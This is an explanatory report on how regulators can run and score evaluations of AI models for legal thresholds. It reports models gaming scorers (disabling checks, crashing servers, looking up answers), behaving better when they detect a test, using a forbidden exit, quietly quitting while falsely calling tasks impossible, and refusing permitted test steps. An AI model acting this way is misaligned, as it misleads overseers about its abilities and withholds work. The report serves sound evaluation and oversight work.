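Appendix 3 is the only one of the three with any legal weight. It requires evaluations to have external validity, reproducibility and internal validity (the result reflects the model's behaviour in the test, not a fault in the method). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, summarises the rest of the appendix. Elicitation must keep testers from underestimating the model or being deceived by it, and must match both the skills of likely attackers and the model's expected use, according to *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Companies must also use qualified outside evaluators, and *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions, which apply if the model is already proven to be comparably safe or if the company can't find such evaluators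 after reasonable efforts.

These duties bind only the companies that sign the Code, not the AI Office when it runs its own tests. But it would be awkward for the AI Office to fine a company based on a test that falls short of the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may influence the minimum standard people expect of AI developers elsewhere.

Until a more complete standard exists, an institute could write its own short one. It could take the aims from Appendix 3 and most of the procedure from the Network, add rules for agents and safeguards, and publish the standard before testing any model.

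### Objections to the NIST draft

Critics of the draft have mostly asked for additions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that accuracy alone gives too little information about how a system behaves. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, usually giving an agent the same task five times. Agents often succeeded on one attempt and failed on the next under identical conditions, and rewording an instruction could make them fail. Models released between early 2024 and late 2025 became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks.

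Suppose model X always solves the same 50 of the institute's 100 tasks and never solves the others, while model Y solves each task on about half of its attempts. Both score about 50%. If attackers get ten tries at each network, X still breaks into half of them, but Y breaks into almost all, since its chance of failing ten times in a row is about one in 1,000. Reporting results for each task, as the Princeton researchers recommend, would show this difference.

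They would also add measures of how well an agent predicts its own failures and how much damage those failures do. These seem more useful to a government buying an agent than to one worried about criminal misuse. A ransomware gang may not care whether an agent occasionally deletes patient records, but a hospital needs to know this before using it.

In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation, and 17 other groups object that the draft says too little about discrimination. NFHA had tried the guidance on language models that recommend homes to buyers, looking for racial bias and for "steering", or directing people towards particular neighbourhoods because of their race. The groups conclude that choosing what to measure matters most, because even a well-run test can miss the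 harm. They want evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and policing to check whether a model treats otherwise identical people differently and whether its results are worse for some groups of people.

The letter also reports that staff who read the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. It adds that a company can withdraw its LLM judge, after which nobody can repeat the scoring. A regulator may have to defend a result years later, so a judge that it can store and run itself would be safer.

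The Box Commons, a much less well-known group, asks NIST in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) to address the use of results for certification. CAISI said from the start that it didn't plan to publish the comments, so NIST hasn't promised a public answer to any of this, and none seems to have appeared. The Network's guide, published almost four months after the comment period closed, doesn't deal with discrimination. It tells evaluators to run several attempts at each item, but mainly to reduce uncertainty, the approach the Princeton researchers had criticised in the NIST draft.

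### Accreditation and proficiency testing

None of these documents gives a regulator an independent check on the people who run the tests. In other fields, that check comes from ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. An accreditation body sends assessors to check whether a laboratory's staff are competent and impartial, whether it has validated its methods, how it calculates uncertainty and whether someone could trace a result back through its records. Accreditation covers only a stated list of tests, so a laboratory accredited to test paint can't claim to be accredited to test drinking water.

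Accreditation would help an institute most in a dispute, since outsiders would already have examined its procedures. It would do less for construct validity, because assessors can easily check that staff counted the successes correctly, but judging whether success on an imitation network predicts success against a real hospital would be much harder. Frequent changes to the tests could also be a problem, because a laboratory may need approval for new methods.

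Accredited laboratories already test some AI products, for example by checking whether an impostor can fool a face-recognition system with a mask. It is less clear whether any accreditation body has approved a laboratory for safety tests of language models. A regulator that wants to hire an accredited evaluator should therefore check which tests the accreditation covers, because accreditation for ordinary software testing would be little evidence of skill at eliciting a model's capabilities.

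Proficiency testing checks results more directly. An organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results. For AI, the organiser could give five institutes the same frozen model and tasks. If four report scores between 41% and 45% and the fifth reports 30%, the fifth probably has a problem with its tools or prompts.

Nobody can build a model with a known amount of hacking ability in the way that the organiser of a chemistry comparison can add a known amount of lead to a water sample. If all five institutes fail to draw out the model's full ability, they will agree on a number that is too low. To detect this problem, the organiser could plant a fault, for example by training the model to refuse a third of the tasks, and check which institutes notice.

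The closest thing public institutes have to a proficiency scheme is the International Network's joint testing of agents, which the UK, Singapore and Japan led. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the members wanted to develop better shared methods for testing problems such as data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks. A full proficiency scheme would also grade each institute and let regulators see the grades. NIST's blind-data programme compares models but does not assess the testers.

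### From the protocol to the final score

The institute first writes a protocol, which is the full set of instructions for the test. It specifies the tasks, prompts, tools, time limits, number of attempts and scoring rules. If the results will support a legal finding, the protocol should also cover awkward cases such as a crashed server, a refusal or an answer that the agent found online.

The institute then registers the protocol. The Network describes preregistration as agreeing on the experiments, and even on draft reports of the results, before the evaluator gets the model. The regulator has already written down what would follow from each result, so the institute can draft its report with blanks for the numbers. Publishing the protocol could reveal secret tasks, so the institute could instead lodge a dated copy with a court or an audit office.

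Next, it has to separate the tasks used for practice from those that count. The Network suggests three groups, with no item in more than one:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, which staff study by hand
- a tuning set of about 70–80% of the items, for improving prompts and settings
- a final set of about 20–30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is finished

For the invented case, this would leave about 25 tasks in the final set, and each task would change the score by four percentage points. The law also sets its limit on the official set of 100 tasks, so the institute couldn't apply it to a score on 25 of them. The Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the number of items in the practice sets matters more than their share of the total. The institute should therefore practise on other tasks and keep all 100 for the final run. It could start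 with Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 hacking exercises, and build about ten new networks that resemble the official ones. Models may have been trained on the Cybench solutions, but the Cybench scores don't count towards the finding.

The institute then tries to elicit the model's best performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* advises running a pilot study and starting from a baseline against which staff can measure each change. Besides rewording prompts and adding tools, researchers might ask the model to plan before it acts, pick the best of several answers, or have several copies of the model criticise each other's work. They record the attempts that failed as well as those that helped. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to 20 times more computing power in training would have.

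Staff next do a small trial run, still on the practice tasks, to check that the tools work, the logs are complete and the scores look plausible. If the developer reports 80% on Cybench and the institute gets 55%, the cloud provider may be running a weaker version of the model, or the institute may have made a setup error. Staff can check the official tasks without exposing them to the model by running a stored solution on each one and seeing whether the scorer accepts it.

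For the full run, the institute freezes the prompts, tools and settings and makes ten attempts at each of the 100 tasks. Some attempts will still fail, and METR (2024) distinguishes "spurious" failures, which don't reflect the model's ability, from "real" ones, which stand. It lets testers correct a spurious failure even during the final test, for example by fixing the cause and running the task again, or by counting the attempt as a success. That is sensible for research, but it gives a regulator's staff too much freedom, especially the option of awarding a success. The protocol should list the faults that justify a rerun, such as a lost connection or a missing program. As with faulty tasks, the person who applies the list shouldn't know the score.

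Finally, before accepting the score, the institute reads the transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what the model wrote and did. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), written by staff from UK AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, explains how to choose which transcripts to read when there are thousands. It recommends looking at passes as well as failures, including successes that took suspiciously few steps, attempts that ran into a limit, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones.

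The records have to be good enough for a stranger to repeat the run. The Network asks evaluators to keep the following:

- the model's version and the company that hosted it
- the exact version of the test code
- every prompt and setting, including whether safeguards were on
- the complete logs of the model and of any LLM judge
- a label on each log that says whether it comes from debugging, tuning or the final run

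The labels protect the institute against the charge that it ran the test several times and reported the score it preferred.

### The same settings or the best settings

Before the institute freezes the settings, it has to decide whether every model should get the same ones. Identical settings look fairer, but a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. Suppose model A scores 46% with a standard prompt and 51% with one the institute has tuned for it, while model B scores 38% and 56%. Tuning puts B ahead of A and takes both models over a 50% limit.

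The International Network always advises using the same scoring rules for every model. Its advice on prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test, so a regulator has to choose them based on the legal question it needs to answer.

If the law limits what a model can do, as in the invented case, the regulator needs the settings that work best for that model, because a criminal will look for the prompt that works, whether or not it is fair to other models. To check a developer's reported score, the regulator should use the developer's settings. To check a company's claim about its chatbot, it should test the product exactly as customers get it. A government buyer should give competing products the same tasks under the conditions its staff will work in.

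Classification under the EU AI Act is harder because it compares models with each other. The comparison is of what the models can do, which suggests testing each one with its best settings. But if the institute spends three weeks tuning one model and three days on the others, any difference in scores may only reflect the difference in effort. A reasonable compromise is to tune every model with the same amount of staff time and computing power, and to publish those amounts. Also reporting each model's score with standard settings would show readers how much the tuning added.

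### When elicitation is too weak

A low score may just mean that the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability. Dubois and colleagues describe a test in which a model made ten attempts at each of the 40 Cybench tasks and did worse than expected. They read some of the transcripts and found that in some cases the agent had declined important steps, often because it considered them too dangerous, and in others it had stopped halfway.

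The team first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but the models had many other ways of refusing. It then had a language model sort the transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to a complete one. On 400 transcripts that a researcher had also labelled, the language model's category matched the researcher's 99% of the time. When the team read the remaining cases, it found models that had quietly given up and claimed the task was impossible, so it widened its definition of a refusal.

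Refusals like these could reverse the finding in the invented case. Suppose the model succeeds on 430 of 1,000 attempts, or 43%, and the transcripts show that it refused on 150 of the others. It then succeeded on 50.6% of the 850 attempts it didn't refuse, which is over the limit. The institute can't simply use the second figure, because the model may have refused mostly on the hardest tasks. It should repeat the 150 attempts with a version that refuses less, or with prompts that prevent refusals.

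Other signs of weak elicitation are repeated error messages, a score well below the developer's own, and a large improvement from a small change to the prompt. If the score was still rising when the tuning budget ran out, the institute has found only a lower bound on the model's ability.

The effort put into elicitation also needs a cap. The Code calls for elicitation to match the people who might misuse the model, and AISI considers their technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. The law in the invented case is about attackers without expert help. If the model exceeds the limit only after specialists retrain it for a month on a large cluster, the result provides little evidence about that threat, unless someone could publish the retrained model for others to use.

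*Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that regulators require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was good enough. If a developer couldn't justify them, development would be halted. That would be drastic, since the paper concedes that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions well. But a regulator can easily require developers to state and defend their assumptions without imposing a halt, and it should require the same of its own institute. The institute would then report which elicitation methods it tried, what each one added and why it stopped trying more.

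### When a model exploits the scorer

Scores can also be too high because a model has found a way to pass without doing the task. NIST reports that CAISI searched its old transcripts for this kind of cheating and found two main types. Some models had looked up the solution, such as an online walkthrough of a hacking exercise. Others had exploited a weakness in the scoring, as when a coding agent switched off the checks its program was supposed to pass.

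CAISI found that cheating led to a success in 0.3% of all transcripts on Cybench, at most 0.2% for each type of cheating on SWE-bench Verified, and 4.8% on an internal test in which agents had to exploit known security flaws. On the internal test, models flooded the server with traffic until it crashed, and the scorer accepted the crash as a successful attack. CAISI treats these figures as minimums. At the 4.8% rate, a model that scored 52% in the invented case would have scored about 47% without cheating.

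NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how CAISI searched large numbers of transcripts for cheating by having three language models review each one. Each reviewer got a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, the intended solution and the original score. It rated its confidence in each finding from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted a case if the average rating was at least 5. An institute that copies this method should have people check a sample of the transcripts that the reviewers passed as well as those they flagged.

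It is better to prevent cheating, which the institute can do by closing known loopholes and stating the rules in the prompt, such as a ban on crashing the server. Smith reports that CAISI considers the decision about internet access especially important, because access lets models search for answers. But real attackers use the internet, and a model without it may look less capable than it is. The institute could give the agent a stored copy of ordinary technical documentation that leaves out anything about the tasks.

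Whether a shortcut counts as cheating depends on the legal question. CAISI wanted to measure whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, and crashing a server doesn't show that. But if the law is about serious cyberattacks, crashing a hospital's server may be exactly the harm the government fears.

METR's June 2026 result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on this decision. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A third way of scoring them gave 71 hours. If a law restricted models with a time horizon of more than 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would avoid the restriction only if those attempts counted as failures. The two higher estimates are also far outside the range that METR can measure reliably.

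A regulator that chose the scoring rule after seeing those numbers would in effect be choosing the verdict. A developer would argue for counting every cheat as a failure, and a worried official could find good reasons for the opposite. The protocol therefore has to define cheating and specify how to score it before the results are known.

When a model takes a shortcut in a test of dangerous ability, the best rule is probably to close the loophole and repeat the attempt, because the first attempt doesn't show whether the model can do the task properly. If a repeat is impossible, the institute can report the score with and without the shortcut counted as a success, as long as the protocol specifies which score decides the case. It should also keep the transcripts of the cheating, since breaking explicit rules to succeed is relevant evidence in an investigation into loss of control.

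### When a model recognises the test

A model can detect from a small clue that it is being tested. AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, was published before anyone noticed that its error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark" in it. Dubois and colleagues cite this as a reason to read everything the model sees, including tool outputs.

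The effect can raise or lower a score. A model that picks up signs of a test may behave better than usual, making its safeguards look stronger than they are. It might also hold back on a test of dangerous ability. On a hacking exercise, a model may refuse less because it treats the exercise as a game with no real victim. In a capability test with safeguards off, fewer refusals could help the institute measure what the model can do.

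The clearest sign that a model is aware of being tested is a transcript in which it mentions a test or a simulation. Dubois and colleagues offer a scanner that looks for such remarks and records whether they appear only in the model's private reasoning. The International Network asks evaluators to report these remarks alongside the score, and considers how to measure unspoken awareness an open research problem.

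An institute can remove obvious clues by giving machines ordinary names, filling them with plausible files and avoiding the stock phrases of well-known benchmarks. It can then estimate how much the remaining clues affect behaviour by running the same tasks twice, once unchanged and once with a plain statement that this is a test. Suppose agents use the forbidden exit from a sealed network in 18 of 200 attempts in the ordinary version, but in four of 200 when the prompt announces a test. The model clearly behaves better when told it is being tested, so even the 9% in the ordinary version may be too low, because some of those agents may have detected the test anyway. Equal rates could mean either that being tested doesn't affect the model's behaviour or that it detected the test both times.

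When a model can detect that it is being tested, findings about what it tends to do become less reliable, and findings about what it can do are affected less. A model that breaks into 60 of 100 protected machines has shown the ability, whether or not it detected the test. Good behaviour in 1,000 attempts is much weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently outside a test. A regulator should therefore look for further evidence, such as incident reports and monitoring after release, before it relies on that record.

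## Deciding whether a score crosses a legal threshold

In the invented case, the institute's agent succeeded on 46% of the cyber tasks, and the law restricts any model that succeeds more than 50% of the time. The model appears to be within the limit, but a different set of similar tasks might have given 43% or 52%. The regulator therefore has to decide how sure it must be before acting, and who should bear the risk if the score is wrong.

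To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the official set has grown to 200 tasks and the agent attempted each one once, succeeding on 92. The earlier plan, with ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, comes after this simpler case.

### Accuracy on these tasks or on all such tasks

The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that testers often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the items in a benchmark. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all items of the same kind, including those nobody has written yet.

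A pupil scores 15 out of 20 on an arithmetic test. If the teacher only wants to know how many of those 20 sums the pupil can do, the pupil's careless slips are the only source of uncertainty. If the teacher wants to know how good the pupil is at arithmetic, the score is a less certain measure because it also depends on which sums were on the test.

A confidence interval for generalised accuracy is wider than one for benchmark accuracy for the same reason. A 95% confidence interval is calculated so that, if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while their generalised accuracy is too close to tell apart. The usual calculation divides the spread of the scores by the square root of the number of items. This gives a valid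 interval for generalised accuracy but too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy.

The law in the invented case refers to success "on an official set of cyber tasks", which literally means benchmark accuracy. But criminals won't attack the official networks, so the set matters only as a stand-in for similar networks, which suggests generalised accuracy. Lawmakers should specify which they mean, because the choice can decide a case. The calculations below use generalised accuracy unless otherwise noted.

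Keller and colleagues also try a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a statistical method common in other fields but rare in AI testing. It estimates each AI model's ability and each item's difficulty together. In its simplest form, the logarithm of the odds of success equals the AI model's ability minus the item's difficulty. An AI model with an ability of 0 therefore has a 50% chance of success on an item with a difficulty of 0, and a 27% chance on an item with a difficulty of 1. The method treats the items' difficulties as draws from a wider population, which lets it produce an estimate for items outside the benchmark.

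The researchers applied this to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (very hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard, and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). The GLMM's estimates of generalised accuracy were close to the simple averages, but its intervals were narrower.

The method can also show why a score is uncertain. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and the other on judging whether arguments are logically valid. According to NIST, the models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question on the table task than on the logic task, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. An institute could therefore make its table score more precise mainly by adding questions, while on the logic task it would gain more from repeated attempts.

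The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, and an institute can check only some of them. A developer's statistician could challenge those assumptions in court. Unless the institute committed to the GLMM before the test, it seems safer to base the legal finding on the simple method and use a GLMM to look for odd items.

### The interval around 46%

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formulas. When each item is scored as a success or a failure, the standard error, which measures how much a score typically differs from the true value, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of items. For a score of 46% on 200 items, it is √(0.46 × 0.54/200), or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 39.1% to 52.9%, so it includes the limit.

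This assumes the tasks are independent. Suppose the institute instead built 40 imitation networks and wrote five tasks for each. An agent that gets past the first obstacle on a network will probably do better on all five, so the institute learns less from these 200 tasks than it would from 200 unrelated ones. *GYROval* (2026) gives the usual correction, which multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is now the number of tasks in a group and ρ is the correlation between them. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 2.2. The 200 tasks are equivalent to about 91 independent ones, the standard error rises to 5.2 points, and the interval runs from 35.8% to 56.2%.

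Corrections of this size occur in practice. Miller tested real models and found that the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one on DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, and nearly double it on a multilingual mathematics benchmark. The institute's 40 groups are also rather few. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that estimates of this kind need about 50, so the interval could still be a little too narrow.

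A formula of this kind doesn't cover every error. It treats the tasks as a random sample of hospital networks, although the institute's staff chose them, and it doesn't account for broken tasks or weak elicitation. If an LLM judge does the scoring, adding more items won't remove the judge's errors, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) argues.

The institute can work out how many tasks it needs before it writes any. Suppose the model's true rate is 46%. The institute wants an 80% chance of showing that this is below 50%, and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model that is exactly at the limit. The number of independent tasks is

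((1.645 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.842 × √(0.46 × 0.54)) / 0.04)²

or about 965. With 200 tasks, the institute would manage to clear such a model only about a quarter of the time. If the tasks came in groups of five with the same correlation as before, it would need more than 2,100.

The number of tasks needed depends heavily on how close the model is to the limit. About 150 independent tasks are enough for a model with a true rate of 40%, but a model at 49% needs about 15,500. No institute is likely to write 15,500 imitation networks, so some models will always be too close to the limit for the test to show which side they are on.

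Miller has a cheaper method for comparing two models, which would suit classification under the EU AI Act. If both models take the same items, the institute can calculate the difference on each item and average those differences. Models tend to find the same items hard, so much of the uncertainty cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' results, the variance falls by half. Even so, in Miller's example it takes about 730 questions to detect a difference of three points reliably. (Miller's paper gives a reduction of a third and 969 questions, because of a slip in the arithmetic.)

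### Why repeated attempts don't replace more tasks

Ten attempts at one network mostly measure performance on that network, so repeating tasks is no substitute for adding new ones, even though an extra attempt takes only some computing time and a new network may take weeks to build. The institute's earlier plan produces 1,000 results from 100 tasks. If the institute entered 1,000 in the formula as the number of items, it would get a standard error of 1.6 points, which is far too small.

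Miller considers a case where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across items from 0 to 100%. One-third of the variance in a single-attempt score comes from which items are in the set, and two-thirds comes from luck on each attempt. Making two attempts at every item instead of one reduces the total variance by a third, and making six reduces it by five-ninths. More attempts can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because they don't affect the variance that comes from the choice of items.

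| Test | Attempts in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one attempt each | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 tasks, ten attempts each | 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 100 tasks, unlimited attempts | Unlimited | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 tasks, one attempt each | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

Repeated attempts do make the estimate of benchmark accuracy more certain, because it doesn't require generalising from the 100 tasks to others. If the model scores 46% under the earlier plan, the interval is about 39.8% to 52.2% for generalised accuracy and about 43.5% to 48.5% for benchmark accuracy. The model is therefore under the limit on the literal reading of the law, but the result is inconclusive on the broader one. With one attempt per task, the institute couldn't make this comparison, because it couldn't tell whether the model failed a task through bad luck or because the task was hard for it.

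Setting the model's deliberate randomness to zero doesn't solve the problem. Miller shows that on a true-or-false test, this can triple the part of the variance that extra attempts can't reduce. It may also change the score.

### The burden of proof decides the case

The 200-task test doesn't show whether the model is over or under the limit, since its true rate could be anywhere from 39% to almost 53%. The model can therefore go on sale if the regulator has to prove that it is dangerous before restricting it, but not if the developer has to prove that it is safe enough to release.

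A third kind of law might base the decision only on which side is more likely to be right. The model would then go on sale, because 46% is nearer to a pass than a fail. But a model exactly at the limit would score 46% or less about one time in seven, and more than one time in five if the tasks come in groups. That may be too often for a government worried about attacks on hospitals.

The EU AI Act seems to place the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim. A provider whose model exceeds the computing power threshold has to argue that the model is an exception, so doubt about the scores probably counts against it. Doubt probably counts against the Commission if it wants to classify a model that used less computing power. The Act requires a "serious and substantiated concern" before a provider can be ordered to reduce a risk, but it gives no percentage, so the Commission may have to choose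 a level of confidence itself and persuade a court that it was reasonable.

In the invented case, the regulator decided that a close result would delay the release until more tests were done. This is sensible, but the developer bears the burden for as long as the tests last. If 500 new tasks still don't settle the question, the regulator will need a default outcome, and it is fairer to announce one at the start. A deadline for the tests would also stop an overcautious official from effectively banning the model by endlessly asking for more evidence.

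### Safety margins and the cost of mistakes

A decision rule expresses the burden of proof in numbers. The simplest rule compares the score with the limit and ignores uncertainty. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026), a study of quality checks in manufacturing, shows that such a rule accepts a borderline case about half the time, however large the sample. Manufacturers handle this with a guard band, a safety margin between the legal limit and the result a product needs to pass. The international standard ISO 14253-1 bases the margin on measurement uncertainty.

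deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes the equivalent for AI. An auditor would certify a system only if the top of the interval for its failure rate is no higher than the legal threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers developers the choice between this approach and a comparison of the average with the threshold. A regulator shouldn't leave that choice to the company, because the average is almost always easier to get under the limit.

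The table applies four rules to the test with 200 independent tasks. Rules that require proof allow at most a 5% chance of error at the limit.

| Rule | Score needed | Result at 46% | Chance of releasing a model truly at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the score with the limit | 50% or less to release | Release | About half |
| The developer must prove the model is under the limit | 43.5% or less to release | No release | About 4% |
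| The regulator must prove the model is over the limit | 56.5% or more to restrict | Release | About 96% |
| Allow an unclear result | 43.5% or less to release, 56.5% or more to restrict | More tests | About 4% after the first round |

The margin should shrink as the test improves. With 965 tasks, a developer would need a score of about 47.4% or less to prove its case, instead of 43.5%, which gives developers a good reason to support larger tests. Some margins don't depend on how precise the measurement is. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) adopts the idea of a guard band from JCGM 106, an international guide on measurement, but sets its ceiling for one kind of error at half the rate of a random guesser. That rule is clear, but a regulator might struggle to justify choosing half.

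The 5% error rate is also only a convention, and a regulator could choose the rate by comparing the harm from the two possible mistakes. If it wrongly allows the release of a dangerous model, criminals may use the model to shut down hospitals. If it wrongly restricts a harmless one, the developer loses sales and security staff lose a tool that could have helped them find weaknesses before criminals do. If the regulator considers the first mistake nine times as harmful as the second, it should restrict any model with more than a 10% chance of being over the limit.

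If the regulator had no earlier view of the model, a score of 46% would leave about a 13% chance that the true rate is above 50% if the tasks are independent, or 22% if they come in groups. If wrongly releasing a model is nine times as harmful as wrongly restricting one, the regulator should restrict the model when that chance is above 10%, which it is in both cases. If it is four times as harmful, the cut-off is 20%, so the regulator should restrict the model only if the tasks are grouped. Few officials will want to say how much worse a hospital attack is than a needless restriction, but any error rate they choose implies a judgment about that.

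The harm from restricting an AI system is easy to overlook. deVadoss points out that a safety record counting only the system's failures will always improve when an authority withdraws the system. Whether people are better off also depends on what they use instead. If staff return to a slower method that does more harm than the failures it prevents, the withdrawal was a mistake even though incidents fell.

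Repeated testing can undermine any of these rules. If a developer can resubmit a model exactly at the limit, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the model has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. deVadoss compares two remedies. The first permits a 2.5% chance of error on the first test and halves it on each later test, so the total never exceeds 5%. This soon becomes very strict. By the tenth submission, a model would need to score about 36% on the 200 tasks. The second, called alpha-investing, gives the developer a budget of permitted error that shrinks with each failed test and grows with each pass. It roughly limits the share of certificates that are wrong, but doesn't guarantee that none will be.

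Halving seems better suited to dangers where a single wrong release could be a disaster, and alpha-investing to ordinary products that change every month. So far, deVadoss has tried both only on artificial data. Whichever method a regulator uses, it should count attempts for each company rather than each model, or a developer could reset the count by renaming the same model. The regulator should also correct for repeated testing in its own extra tests. If it plans two rounds, it could allow an error rate of 2.5% in each.

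### China's pass marks for generative AI

China has put numerical pass marks into a national standard. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually known as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It supports the registration of chatbots and other generative AI services that could shape public opinion. Its main test checks answers for 31 kinds of risk, including incitement to overthrow the state, age discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets.

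| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 2,000 | 1,000 for human graders and 1,000 for automated tools | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

Unlike with a vague duty to be safe, companies know what they have to achieve, and a service can't pass by refusing everything. But the standard compares each score directly with the pass mark, without allowing for chance variation.

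Suppose a service gives acceptable answers to 89% of the questions of this kind that users might ask. On a random sample of 1,000, it will score at least 90% about 17% of the time. A service with a true rate of 91% will score below 90% about 12% of the time. These figures are for one check, but the standard requires a pass from both the human graders and the automated tools. If the two checks used separate questions and made no grading errors, the 89% service would pass both about 3% of the time, and the 91% service would fail at least one about 23% of the time. The two samples can overlap, so the real figures are probably between those for one check and those for two.

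The double check therefore protects the public more and companies less. A safety margin would do the same more predictably. To prove a rate of at least 90% with 1,000 questions, a service would need to score about 91.6%. The refusal tests are less precise because their samples are smaller. A service with a true refusal rate of 94% on questions it should refuse will still pass more than a quarter of the time.

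A more serious weakness is that an average can hide a complete failure on one kind of risk. As few as 20 of the 2,000 questions in the bank may concern trade secrets, so a service that revealed a secret every time could still score 99%. A separate pass mark for each risk would catch this, but 20 questions are too few to support one. A service that answers only 90% of such questions acceptably in the long run has a 12% chance of answering all 20 acceptably. An authority would need at least 29 questions, all answered acceptably, to be 95% confident that the rate on that risk is above 90%. deVadoss calculates that if a category makes up 1% of traffic, a separate guarantee for it takes about 100 times as many questions when they are sampled at random from all traffic as when the category is tested directly.

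The standard also sets rules for building a question bank instead of using one official set, and it expects testers to update the bank at least once a month, which helps against contamination. But scoring 90% on an easy bank is a lower standard than scoring 90% on a hard one, so the authority would have to check the banks as well as the scores.

### Where thresholds come from

The Chinese standard doesn't explain why 90% is enough, and most other thresholds are similarly unexplained. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds that leading AI companies set their limits for dangerous capabilities ad hoc and with little justification. OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, such as automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's limit depends on whether the model adds expected harm "at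 severe scale", so a model could cross OpenAI's limit without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped its provisional cyber category in February 2026.

Expert judgement plays some part in all of these. At OpenAI, staff and outside experts help describe possible threats, and an internal safety group approves the descriptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the company for not linking the resulting limits to a stated level of acceptable risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't say what chance of such harm is too high. That is a political question, which a regulator has a better claim to answer than a company's own committee.

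Human baselines are easier to explain to the public. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta threshold for models that find and exploit flaws in popular software that expert teams would need a month or more to find. Amazon's threshold refers to helping a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking.

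A human baseline is useful only if tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models. In Cybench, the fastest human team's time on a task is a good guide to whether a model will solve it. In NIST's study, however, the difficulty labels that question writers gave to the GPQA-Diamond questions were only weakly related to the 22 models' performance. The labels may have been poor, since they record a writer's opinion rather than the time people actually took. A regulator that wants a human baseline should therefore measure people doing the tasks.

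Threat modelling starts from the harm and works back to a score. Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success. In an invented example, 1,000 attempts a year, a 2% success rate and $1 million in damage per success give an expected harm of $20 million a year. If a new model raises the attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 3%, it adds $16 million, for a total of $36 million.

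They then adjust the added harm for how the developer releases the model. The harm might fall to a quarter, or $4 million, if only vetted customers can use the model, and might double to $32 million if anyone can download the weights. A single score limit for every kind of release would not account for this difference, so a law could reasonably set a stricter limit for models with published weights.

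The limits that Anterola and colleagues propose rest on weak evidence. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, but losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. They describe many of their other figures as their own assumptions, and they found too little evidence to propose a limit for biological weapons. Their work is more useful as a method than as a source of limits that a government could adopt now.

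Jackson and colleagues suggest representing the uncertainty with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events with a probability for each link. For phishing, the network might connect a model's skill at writing personal emails with the chance that a message gets past a spam filter and the chance that someone clicks on it. If filters improve, the regulator changes one link and recalculates the risk. The regulator could also find which uncertain link affects the risk most and fund a study of it.

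### From a score to a probability of harm

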